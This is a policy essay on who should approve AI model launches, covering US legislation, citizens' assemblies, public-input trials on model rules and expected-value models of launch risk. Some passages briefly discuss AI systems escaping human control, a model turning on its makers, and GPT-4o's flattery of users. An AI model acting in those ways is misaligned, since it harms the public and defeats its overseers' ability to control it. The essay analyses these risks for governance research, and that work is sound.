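None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Thune and Cruz will therefore lose control of the Senate's timetable. Lau and colleagues also cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting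 the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it.

The new majority still can't legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and, with every member of the House voting, 31 Republican representatives to override him.

### What the states can do

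State laws mostly require developers to disclose risks. California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models at launch, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. An earlier version of the act also banned launching a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not. Illinois has added safety audits, and in October 2026 California created a process for validating AI auditors.

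These laws let a state punish a large developer for hiding a risk or failing to report an incident, but they do not give its officials a general power to forbid a launch that the developer has honestly described as dangerous. Congress may also limit these laws. Anthropic's draft and the Senate negotiators' draft would override some state laws, while Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would reportedly override only those less strict than the federal rules.

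### Can one body license a general technology?

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball objects to licensing even when a legislature properly authorises it. Ball worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and helped write its AI Action Plan. He accepts that leaving developers alone is unlikely to work, but argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for a single body to understand. The same model may write software, advise patients and help an army plan its supplies. To judge all these uses, a regulator would need expertise in almost everything. It would also face political pressure from both AI companies and anti-AI campaigners. Ball also considers a licence "too deep a concentration of power" over such a fundamental technology.

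He proposes that the federal government require openness about the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and pay for specialised testing. Private organisations would check developers' claims about their safeguards. This would give other decision-makers much better information, but the inspectors could not stop a launch, and neither could the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised.

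Turan (2026) reports that two days before Lutnick's letter, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for American AI rules modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration. He wrote that AI models, "like airplanes", should have to pass technical tests and audits, and that the government should block or reverse the release of those that fail. According to Rozenshtein, he also asked in the essay for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

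The analogy answers part of Ball's objection. An aviation regulator judges whether an aircraft is safe to fly and leaves smuggling by air to the police. An AI regulator could likewise limit itself to a few catastrophic dangers in the most capable models, while health and financial regulators continued to deal with medical advice and loans. It would then need experts in cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, a wide but manageable range.

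The comparison is weaker in other respects. Aviation engineers agree on what counts as a crash and have decades of accident records, whereas AI testers still disagree about how to measure the dangers they are looking for. Certifying a new airliner takes years, but Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. Aircraft regulators also depend on the companies they supervise. The Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An AI regulator would be under even greater pressure to leave checks to the developers, because they employ so many of the people who understand the models.

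Ball's worry about concentrated power therefore applies even to a narrow licence, and large developers might gain from such a system, which is a separate reason for caution. But officials can have this power without a licensing law. In June, a government that had no such law shut down two models with a private letter, based on one company's report about another. Rasser proposes a review agency created by statute, with its own experts, emergency powers written for AI, and safeguards against industry and political influence. If one office tested the models, another decided and a court heard appeals, no single official would have as much power over a launch as Lutnick had that Friday.

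## Giving the public a part in the decision

Most of the people put at risk by a launch hear about it afterwards, whether a chief executive or a government minister approves it. Elections are too rare and cover too many subjects to give them a say over a particular model. A citizens' assembly is a more practical way to involve them. An organiser chooses a small group of people by lottery, gives them time and expert help to study an issue, and asks them for a recommendation or a decision.

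### How a citizens' assembly works

In November 2025, EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland, together with the University of Geneva. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), EPFL wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses supplied by the Federal Statistical Office, asking people to fill in a questionnaire and inviting them to volunteer for four days of meetings. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 volunteered.

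About 49 per cent of the volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44 per cent of everyone who replied, and a smaller share were on the political right. To balance the group, the organisers adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection by age, sex, education and politics, and then drew 40 members at random. This method can correct only for traits the organisers know about, and not for whatever led 177 people to volunteer two weekends to talk about AI when most of the 7,000 did not reply.

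On the first day, the members heard a lecture on how AI works and questioned two members of parliament about regulation and security. They heard more experts on the second day, then worked in small groups to identify the issues that mattered most to them. On the third day, they narrowed eight groups of issues to five and set objectives for each. They spent the last day drafting proposals, voting where they disagreed, and editing the wording together. Their 20 proposals included a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance, and a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses.

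Members of an assembly can't learn to check the results of a cybersecurity test in four days, but they don't need to if specialists estimate the risk and the assembly decides how much of it is acceptable. The greater danger is that members who know little at the start will depend heavily on whoever briefs them.

In the Swiss case, the main lecturer was a professor at the EPFL centre that organised the assembly and helped to pay for it. The members left with a more favourable view of AI, and one of their proposals was lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as an example. This doesn't prove bias, since the members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and people may like AI more once they understand it. But an AI company that briefed an assembly on its own model would have a far stronger motive to influence it. Members of such an assembly should therefore be able to call their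 own witnesses, and somebody other than the developer should write the question. In Radio New Zealand's *The House* (2026), the constitutional lawyer Andrew Butler likewise emphasises how organisers frame the issue and whom they bring into the room.

### Which part of a launch decision an assembly could take

An assembly is best suited to setting the values and limits that apply to many launches. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) argue that the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost of involving them. One of their examples is choosing the safety thresholds that a model must meet before release. An assembly could decide how much extra danger to hospitals is tolerable in return for better software, and a regulator could then apply that limit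 to each model.

Setting limits in advance also largely answers the objection that assemblies are slow. The Swiss members met for four days, but recruiting them took weeks, and EPFL published their proposals in February 2026. Developers can launch new models only months apart, so an assembly for every model would delay most launches or report too late. Ovadya and colleagues reply that better methods can make public deliberation faster. Governments can also be slow to start assemblies. An Irish parliamentary committee called for a citizens' assembly on AI in December 2025, as RTÉ reported, and in June 2026 Fine Gael was still urging ministers to create one (*Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

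For an individual launch, a standing panel whose members already had the basic training could meet within days. It would make sense to call on the panel only for the most dangerous models, or when the regulator and the developer disagreed. The panel would need to be fairly large. Max Rashbrooke, who took part in the discussion Radio New Zealand reported, suggests that 100 representative people would probably reach much the same conclusions as the whole country. Suppose 60 per cent of the public would reject a model after hearing the evidence. A random panel of 100 would then have a majority against it about 97 per cent of the time, and a panel of 40 about 87 per cent. If only 55 per cent would reject it, the panel of 100 would have a majority against it about 82 per cent of the time. A close vote is therefore weak evidence of what the public would think, even if the selection is perfectly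 random.

Secrecy is a harder problem for a panel that judges a single model, because the evidence that a model is dangerous may show someone how to carry out an attack. Specialists could write a summary without the dangerous details, and a few panel members, drawn by lot and bound to secrecy, could check it against the full file. Security checks would exclude some people and make this group less representative, but the arrangement would still be better than having the whole panel rely on an unchecked summary from the developer.

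A review after the launch avoids much of the time pressure, and the reviewers can see what harm occurred. A panel could examine whether the deciders respected the limits and whether they took seriously warnings such as the testers' unease about GPT-4o. It could not withdraw a model whose weights were already public, so its main use would be to correct the rules for later launches.

### From consultation to binding power

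A company can hold an impressive public assembly and then ignore its recommendations. To help people recognise such cases, Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale of six Democracy Levels, which measures how much power a decision-maker has handed over. The examples in the right-hand column apply their definitions to a launch.

| Level | What the public process does | Example for a launch |
|---|---|---|
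| L0 | Nothing | The chief executive decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the decider, who chooses when to ask and what to do with the answer | A company asks an assembly about a model and then makes up its own mind |
| L2 | Produces a decision that takes effect unless the decider vetoes or amends it in a way fixed beforehand | A panel's refusal stands unless the board overrides it under published rules |
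| L3 | Produces a binding decision | The board cannot override the panel |
| L4 | Starts automatically under stated conditions and binds the decider | Every model above a stated ability goes to the panel |
| L5 | Also controls when and how such processes take place | Public bodies decide which models need a panel and how it works |

The largest practical change comes between L1 and L2. At L1 a company can quietly drop advice it dislikes, but at L2 it can do so only through a publicly known procedure. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a company might put decisions about releasing new models at L2 while giving the public more power over how the models behave. The panel would need the power to block a dangerous launch, but not to force a launch, since the developer should always be free to hold its own model back.

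A process can reach a high level without being democratic. Ovadya and colleagues put the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts at L4 because they regularly bind Meta, even though the company did not design the board to represent the public. They also warn that giving binding power to a badly informed or unrepresentative group can be risky. The main trials on AI have not yet raised that problem, because none has gone beyond L1.

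### Collective Constitutional AI

The best-documented trial began in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to judge its own answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) explain how they replaced the company's list with one from the public.

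The organisers recruited 1,002 adults, roughly representative of the United States by age, gender, income and region. Participants used the online platform Polis to vote on proposed rules and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The organisers removed duplicates and statements they considered unusable or irrelevant, which left 275.

Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers scored each rule by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it, and kept rules that scored at least 0.723. A rule with 85 per cent support in one group and 88 per cent in the other would score 0.75 and pass. A rule with 95 per cent support in the larger group and 60 per cent in the smaller would score 0.57 and fail, even if about 83 per cent of all participants backed it. The process therefore demanded more than a majority,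 although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule. It still gave little protection to a minority too small or scattered to form its own group.

The organisers strongly influenced the result. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because early trials without this filter had produced poor data. The filter partly met the objection about expertise, but it excluded people whom the technology might still affect. The organisers also wrote 21 opening statements and chose the cut-off so that the public's list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's. They removed the statement that an AI should report illegal activity, because a constitution could not give the model that ability. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation, which was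 to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and not to decide whether the company should launch it.

About half the ideas on the two lists overlapped. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed about equally well in language and maths, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. This is good evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but weaker evidence that the model followed the public's wishes, because the researchers could not directly measure how closely it followed its constitution.

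According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic used only one clause of the public's constitution to train a model that it deployed. The clause, on respect for disability rights, was added for the Claude 3 models. In January 2026 the company published *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's own intentions for the model and is the "final authority" on them. Outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped to write it, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*.

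The legal scholar Gilad Abiri thinks a company cannot give its model's constitution democratic authority on its own. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes that citizens draft a constitution through hearings and assemblies, and that every developer of frontier models in the jurisdiction be required to train on it. Since the rule would bind all of them, no developer would lose customers to a local rival that ignored it. But a model trained on good principles can still be too dangerous to launch if criminals can steal it or get around its training, so the public would also need a say in the launch itself.

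### OpenAI's democratic inputs

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public set rules for AI systems, within the limits of the law (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The grants covered only how models should behave, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, so the programme did not cover the decision to launch a model.

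One of the funded teams found that 85 per cent of its participants supported a clause requiring regular updates to AI policy. Such a clause is hard to object to, so the figure is weak evidence about whether people could agree on a difficult case. Rappler also reported that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. OpenAI responded to the programme by creating a Collective Alignment team to bring public views into its work.

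That team published its largest trial in August 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 prompts that OpenAI selected. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. The two rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

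The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the written rules match public opinion, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. Staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and after an internal review OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. It also said it was less likely to accept changes to rules with more authority in the Spec's hierarchy, which limited the public's influence over them. OpenAI was unusually open about these limits, but the process remained at L1.

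### Forums and panels since 2025

In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on AI agents with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, involving 503 people from the United States and India. The lab's *People Shaping AI* explains that outside academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials for balance, and that participants discussed the issues in small groups and questioned experts. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones, unless users had protections such as approving an action before the agent completed it.

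The guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions presuppose that companies will launch agents. Meta called the forum an important step towards understanding what people expect, but did not promise to change any product because of it.

Governments have been similarly cautious. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries took part in a three-month panel on democracy, which also covered AI. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reported that their 23 recommendations will "inform" the European Commission's work. There is no global assembly with power over AI, though Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* is a campaign to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance.

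| Trial | Sample | Subject | What happened to the result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Rules for a chatbot | Anthropic used one clause in a deployed model | L1 |
| OpenAI's Collective Alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Preferred answers to selected prompts | OpenAI adopted some changes after internal review | L1 |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | Uses of AI agents and controls on them | Companies received the findings, without a duty to act | L1 |
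| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 people | National policy on AI | EPFL published 20 proposals for politicians and society | L1 at most |
| EU citizens' panel | About 150 people | Democracy, including AI | The Commission will consider 23 recommendations | L1 |

The Swiss assembly is "L1 at most" because no decision-maker had asked for its advice or promised to answer it. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* treats acting on the results as part of the process, along with designing and running the assembly. A government could easily do more by promising to answer each proposal in writing within, say, three months. That would still be L1, but ministers would have to explain any rejections.

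### Whom people want to decide

Surveys reach more people than assemblies do, but they record opinions that people may have formed only when asked. The 734 people who answered EPFL's questionnaire rated how far they trusted various organisations "to develop and use AI responsibly" and said who "should bear the primary responsibility for the governance of AI and its impacts".

| Organisation | High trust | Should have primary responsibility |
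|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 57% | Not among the reported answers |
| Swiss government or authorities | 42% | 31% |
| Independent oversight bodies, such as expert committees | Not among the reported answers | 17% |
| European Union | 27% | 8% |
| International organisations | 27% | 7% |
| Technology companies | 10% | 6% |
| Social media companies | About 2% | Not among the reported answers |
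| Don't know | Not reported | 27% |

Trust in technology companies is clearly low, but it is unclear what the best alternative would be. Universities ranked first on trust but were not among the answers on governance, so the second column cannot show whether people would have preferred them to the government. If the people who chose "don't know" had skipped the question instead, the government's share would have risen from 31 to about 42 per cent.

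People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. When EPFL AI Center asked the same people whether public authorities should strictly control the development of AI, 70 per cent agreed. But only 46 per cent chose the Swiss government, the EU or an international organisation when asked who should have primary responsibility. Agreeing with a general statement is easier than picking one institution from a list. Only about one in ten of the people EPFL contacted replied, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject discouraged some who knew little about AI from responding. Random sampling error alone would be about four percentage points either way.

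*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think government regulation of AI is urgent. It also cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to set limits on AI. That option is attractive partly because it doesn't specify who would appoint the experts, and respondents might feel differently about experts chosen by a president they dislike.

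Asking people to compare AI with an unpopular alternative can also produce a surprising answer. Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 58 per cent of participants in the Global Dialogues, an international series of surveys, agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. Some may have been expressing a low opinion of their local politicians. Only 28 per cent agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities when it calculates a better outcome, so the 58 per cent should not be read as support for letting AI systems govern.

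Frazier (2026) observes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls indicate only broadly how the public might judge particular proposals. A more useful survey would describe a specific dispute, such as a regulator and a developer disagreeing over a model that might help criminals attack hospitals, and ask who should have the final say. Half the respondents could choose from a list of possible deciders that includes a randomly selected citizens' panel, and the other half from the same list without the panel. Comparing their answers would show which deciders lose support when the panel is an option.

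## Weighing expected harm against expected benefit

A company, a regulator and a citizens' panel all need some way to compare the good a model may do with the harm it may cause. The best-known method is to calculate expected value. The decider lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each (v) by its probability (p), and adds up the results:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a medical model will save 5,000 lives and has a 1 per cent chance of helping criminals carry out attacks that kill 100,000 people. The expected deaths are 1 per cent of 100,000, or 1,000, so the launch has an expected value of 4,000 lives saved. By this criterion, whoever decides should launch the model unless another option, such as launching later with better safeguards, has a higher expected value. The figure of 4,000 is an average of two possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.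 The launch will either save 5,000 lives or lead to 95,000 more deaths than it prevents.

### Eight thousand expected deaths

Häggström applies this method to extinction. If a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000. Hardly anyone would approve a product that was certain to kill 8,000 people, so by this method launching the model seems unacceptable.

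Häggström takes the figure seriously but does not think it settles the matter, because the figure comes from multiplying a very small probability by a very large harm. The classic example of such reasoning is Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Decision theorists still disagree about whether such calculations are a sound guide to action.

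Weighing harm against benefit becomes harder as the potential harm grows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated, on conservative assumptions, that 10^16 people could still live on Earth in the future. If their lives count too, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to 10 billion expected deaths. Some of Bostrom's more speculative estimates, which include people living in other galaxies, are so large that even a 10^-30 probability of extinction gives trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks that crossing a street carries a greater risk than that of setting off a global catastrophe, so anyone who took these calculations literally would have to avoid even everyday activities. He therefore doesn't claim that taking a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is always wrong, or specify how large a benefit would justify it.

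### The Faust parameter and repeated launches

Some people prefer to set a maximum acceptable risk directly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* (2023), while he was working on safety at OpenAI, for the highest probability of existential catastrophe that someone would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the risk of extinction above which a person would want AI development to stop.

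Aaronson explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that the 2 per cent was the risk he would tolerate, though many readers had taken it for a forecast. He separately estimated a chance of about 2 per cent that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

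A Faust parameter makes a poor limit for a single launch, because the risk builds up over a series. If each of n independent launches has a probability p of catastrophe, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each launch carries a 2 per cent risk, the cumulative risk reaches 18 per cent after ten launches and passes 50 per cent at the 35th. Keeping the cumulative risk of 35 launches to 2 per cent would require limiting each launch to a risk of about 0.058 per cent, or one in 1,700.

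Risk under a monthly limit adds up in the same way. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each leading company may create at, for example, 1 per cent a month. One company at that cap would create a risk of about 11 per cent over a year. Five such companies would together create a risk of about 45 per cent over the same period, if their risks were independent.

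The risks of real launches are not fully independent. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that every model of a certain type will turn on its makers at the first opportunity, and otherwise all of them are safe. Then 35 launches carry the same total risk as one, and surviving the first is strong evidence that the rest are safe. But newer models are usually more capable than older ones, so a good record is weaker evidence about the next launch than it would be for 35 copies of the same model. A decision-maker who relies on the risks being linked should have to explain what links them.

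### Jones on growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in order to become richer. In his simpler model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone, δ. Society chooses how many years to run it. Running it for longer is worthwhile until:

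v(c) = g / δ

Here g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v(c) is roughly 6 today. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

If the risk is 1 per cent a year, g / δ is 10, and society should run the AI until v(c) has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Jones first assumes logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Consumption must then grow about 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three total risk of extinction. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, g / δ is only 5, which is already below 6, so society should not run the AI at all.

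Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and the model's result depends on which one is used. The result depends just as much on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value faster (γ = 2 in economists' notation), the model justifies only four and a half years of use at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, for a total risk of 4 per cent.

In his second model, Jones assumes that all the risk comes at once and calculates the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. AI can either raise growth to 10 per cent or make everyone infinitely rich, and it may also halve the death rate.

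| How fast extra wealth loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite wealth adds little in the lower rows because well-being has a ceiling there. When γ = 2, life today scores 6 on Jones's scale and life with infinite wealth scores 7. Going from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or 14 per cent. Ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, which brings the limit down to about 7 per cent.

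Longer life has no such ceiling. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, and people can reasonably accept some risk of dying now in exchange for a much lower risk of dying later. Medical gains therefore account for the high limits in the lower rows. A developer who cites Jones to defend a risky launch should have evidence that its AI system will greatly lengthen lives, since evidence of higher profits or faster growth would support only a limit of a few per cent.

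### Bostrom on launching superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) bases his whole case on longer life. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, because everyone now alive will die without some great medical advance. He deliberately counts only people who already exist. In his model, they have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, rejuvenation treatments keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everybody dies at once.

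Let x be the probability of failure. If the only alternative is never to launch, launching now increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent

The limit is as high as 97 per cent because of the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. The result also depends on counting a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as next year. Discounting future years by 3 per cent a year, a rate Bostrom uses in later versions, lowers the limit to about 44 per cent if life is no better after the launch than before.

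The choice is usually between launching now and launching later, so Bostrom adds time to the model. The risk of failure starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it at a rate r. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The expected remaining life of someone alive today, if the launch takes place in t years, is:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

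The part before the plus sign is the time people can expect to live while they wait. The rest is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. The best time to launch is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately gives the longest expected life.

### Two decisions about waiting a year

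Suppose a year of safety research removes a quarter of a system's risk. Whether the year is worth it then depends on how dangerous the system is to begin with.

| Risk of failure now | Risk after a year | Expected years of life if launched now | Expected years of life if launched in a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 1,120 | 1,162 | Wait |
| 4% | 3% | 1,344 | 1,325 | Launch now |

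In Bostrom's model, about 2.5 per cent of people die while they wait. Waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by five percentage points, but not if it cuts the risk by only one. For the more dangerous system, the best delay is about 3.3 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 8 per cent.

But the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent, about 200 million people would die in the first year. Bostrom gives the actual number of deaths as 170,000 a day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the population. The actual rate is lower because most people are unlikely to die for several decades. With the actual rate, waiting a year is slightly better even for the system with a 4 per cent risk, at 1,348 years against 1,344. Launching now is still better if the risk is 2 per cent and would fall to 1.5, at 1,372 years against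 1,369. The correction matters most for delays of a few months or years, which are the ones that developers and governments consider.

Delaying a launch leads to deaths only if the system would have prevented them. A new coding assistant will not prevent 62 million deaths, so its developer should not count them as a harm of waiting. For an ordinary product, the number of lives lost to delay is much smaller. Suppose a medical model would save 10,000 people a year and carries the one-in-a-million risk of extinction from Häggström's example. Waiting a year to halve that risk would prevent 4,000 expected deaths, but 10,000 people would die who could have been saved, so by expected value the developer should not wait.

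Some of Bostrom's results are hard to accept. If the risk of failure is 50 per cent and safety research removes only a hundredth of it each year, immediate launch is the best choice under the formula, because waiting lowers the risk so little. Bostrom recognises that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. When he allows for this by giving each extra year of life less value than the one before, the best delays get longer, though usually not by much.

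His most useful refinement is about when to pause. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can study the system itself and use it in their work, and then to slow as they run out of easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then wait a few months or years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also shows that a decision-maker with informative safety tests should launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance.

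Häggström thinks Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is dangerous. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that most people do not want what Bostrom's model assumes they want. He thinks that if people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, most would reject the question as absurd and would not accept even 1 per cent. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent and leaves out future generations. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that counting only existing people was not his considered view, but might form part of a better one.

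That is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it also means nobody should cite its results as a complete case for a launch. Bostrom says they do not support any particular policy on their own.

### If future generations count

Extinction would prevent every future life, while a delay mostly postpones benefits. If we use Bostrom's old estimate of 10^16 future people, a one-year delay, during which 62 million people would die, would be worth accepting if it reduced extinction risk by just six in a billion, so almost any useful safety research would justify a long delay.

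The main limit on waiting is then the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease, destroys humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares that background risk with the risk of the launch. In the model, humanity is most likely to survive both if it keeps waiting only while another year of safety research would raise the chance of a successful launch by more than that year's background risk.

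In Bostrom's model, immediate launch was best for the system with a 4 per cent risk of failure, which safety research reduces by a quarter each year. If only humanity's survival matters, the best delay depends on the background risk, meaning the risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1 per cent a year, it is best to wait eight and a half years, until the system's risk has fallen to about 0.35 per cent, but if it is 1 per cent a year, the best delay is only seven months. Decision-makers who care about future generations therefore also need to estimate these other dangers, and that estimate is at least as uncertain as the estimate of the system's risk.

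Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might then not make the world safer, because these people would launch earlier.

In Jones's models, giving future people more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. When γ = 2 and AI brings infinite wealth but no medical progress, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 per cent, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because Jones assumes a constant birth rate, so longer lives make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent. Even this example treats a world with twice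 as many people but half the chance of surviving as no worse than the present one. Jones concedes that many people regard extinction as worse than the same expected number of separate deaths, and would therefore accept less risk.

### If a later launch would be safer

Waiting reduces the risk only if somebody uses the time to learn about safety. Gan separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of moving to a more powerful one. A pause in development stops only the second danger, so if nobody learns anything about safety during the pause, the existing models have longer to cause harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also derives this result.

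Gan gives a numerical example of how much a productive delay could achieve. A company developing at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts, and has a 75 per cent chance of losing control of it. In the alternative, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research. Its computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts developing a year late, it can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. The risk falls to 8 per cent, but customers get nothing for the first two years and, over five years, lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received.

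Those figures depend on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured, and on a starting risk that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's judgement. The example is therefore a poor basis for predicting the result of a pause, though it does give a good reason to ask what a company will do during one. Coding errors can also change a model's results. Tom Houlden (2024) added pauses to Jones's model in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, and in August 2025 he corrected his code after finding an error that had hidden cases in which pausing was best.

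People may also learn about a technology by using it, which is an argument for launching. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) contrasts two economic models. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually if society learns about the dangers over time. Joshua Gans finds that faster adoption is generally better if the learning comes from adoption itself. Gans's argument suits common, reversible faults, such as the flattery in GPT-4o, but not a danger that could kill everyone the first time it appeared, or a model whose weights the developer cannot take back.

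### Unknown and tiny probabilities

Weighing expected harm against expected benefit requires a probability of disaster, and Häggström points out that nobody has a reliable one for a new AI model. A precise result can hide that this probability is a guess, and a company that wants to launch will be tempted to guess low.

It helps to work out how high the risk would have to be to change the decision, as Jones does in his second model. Suppose the benefits of a launch would justify a risk of up to 5 per cent. If serious estimates range from 0.01 to 1 per cent, the decider can go ahead without knowing which is right. If they range from 1 to 30 per cent, expected value alone cannot settle the matter, and the decider has to find better evidence or decide who should bear the burden of proof. Anyone who approves the launch without estimating the risk is still acting as if it were low enough.

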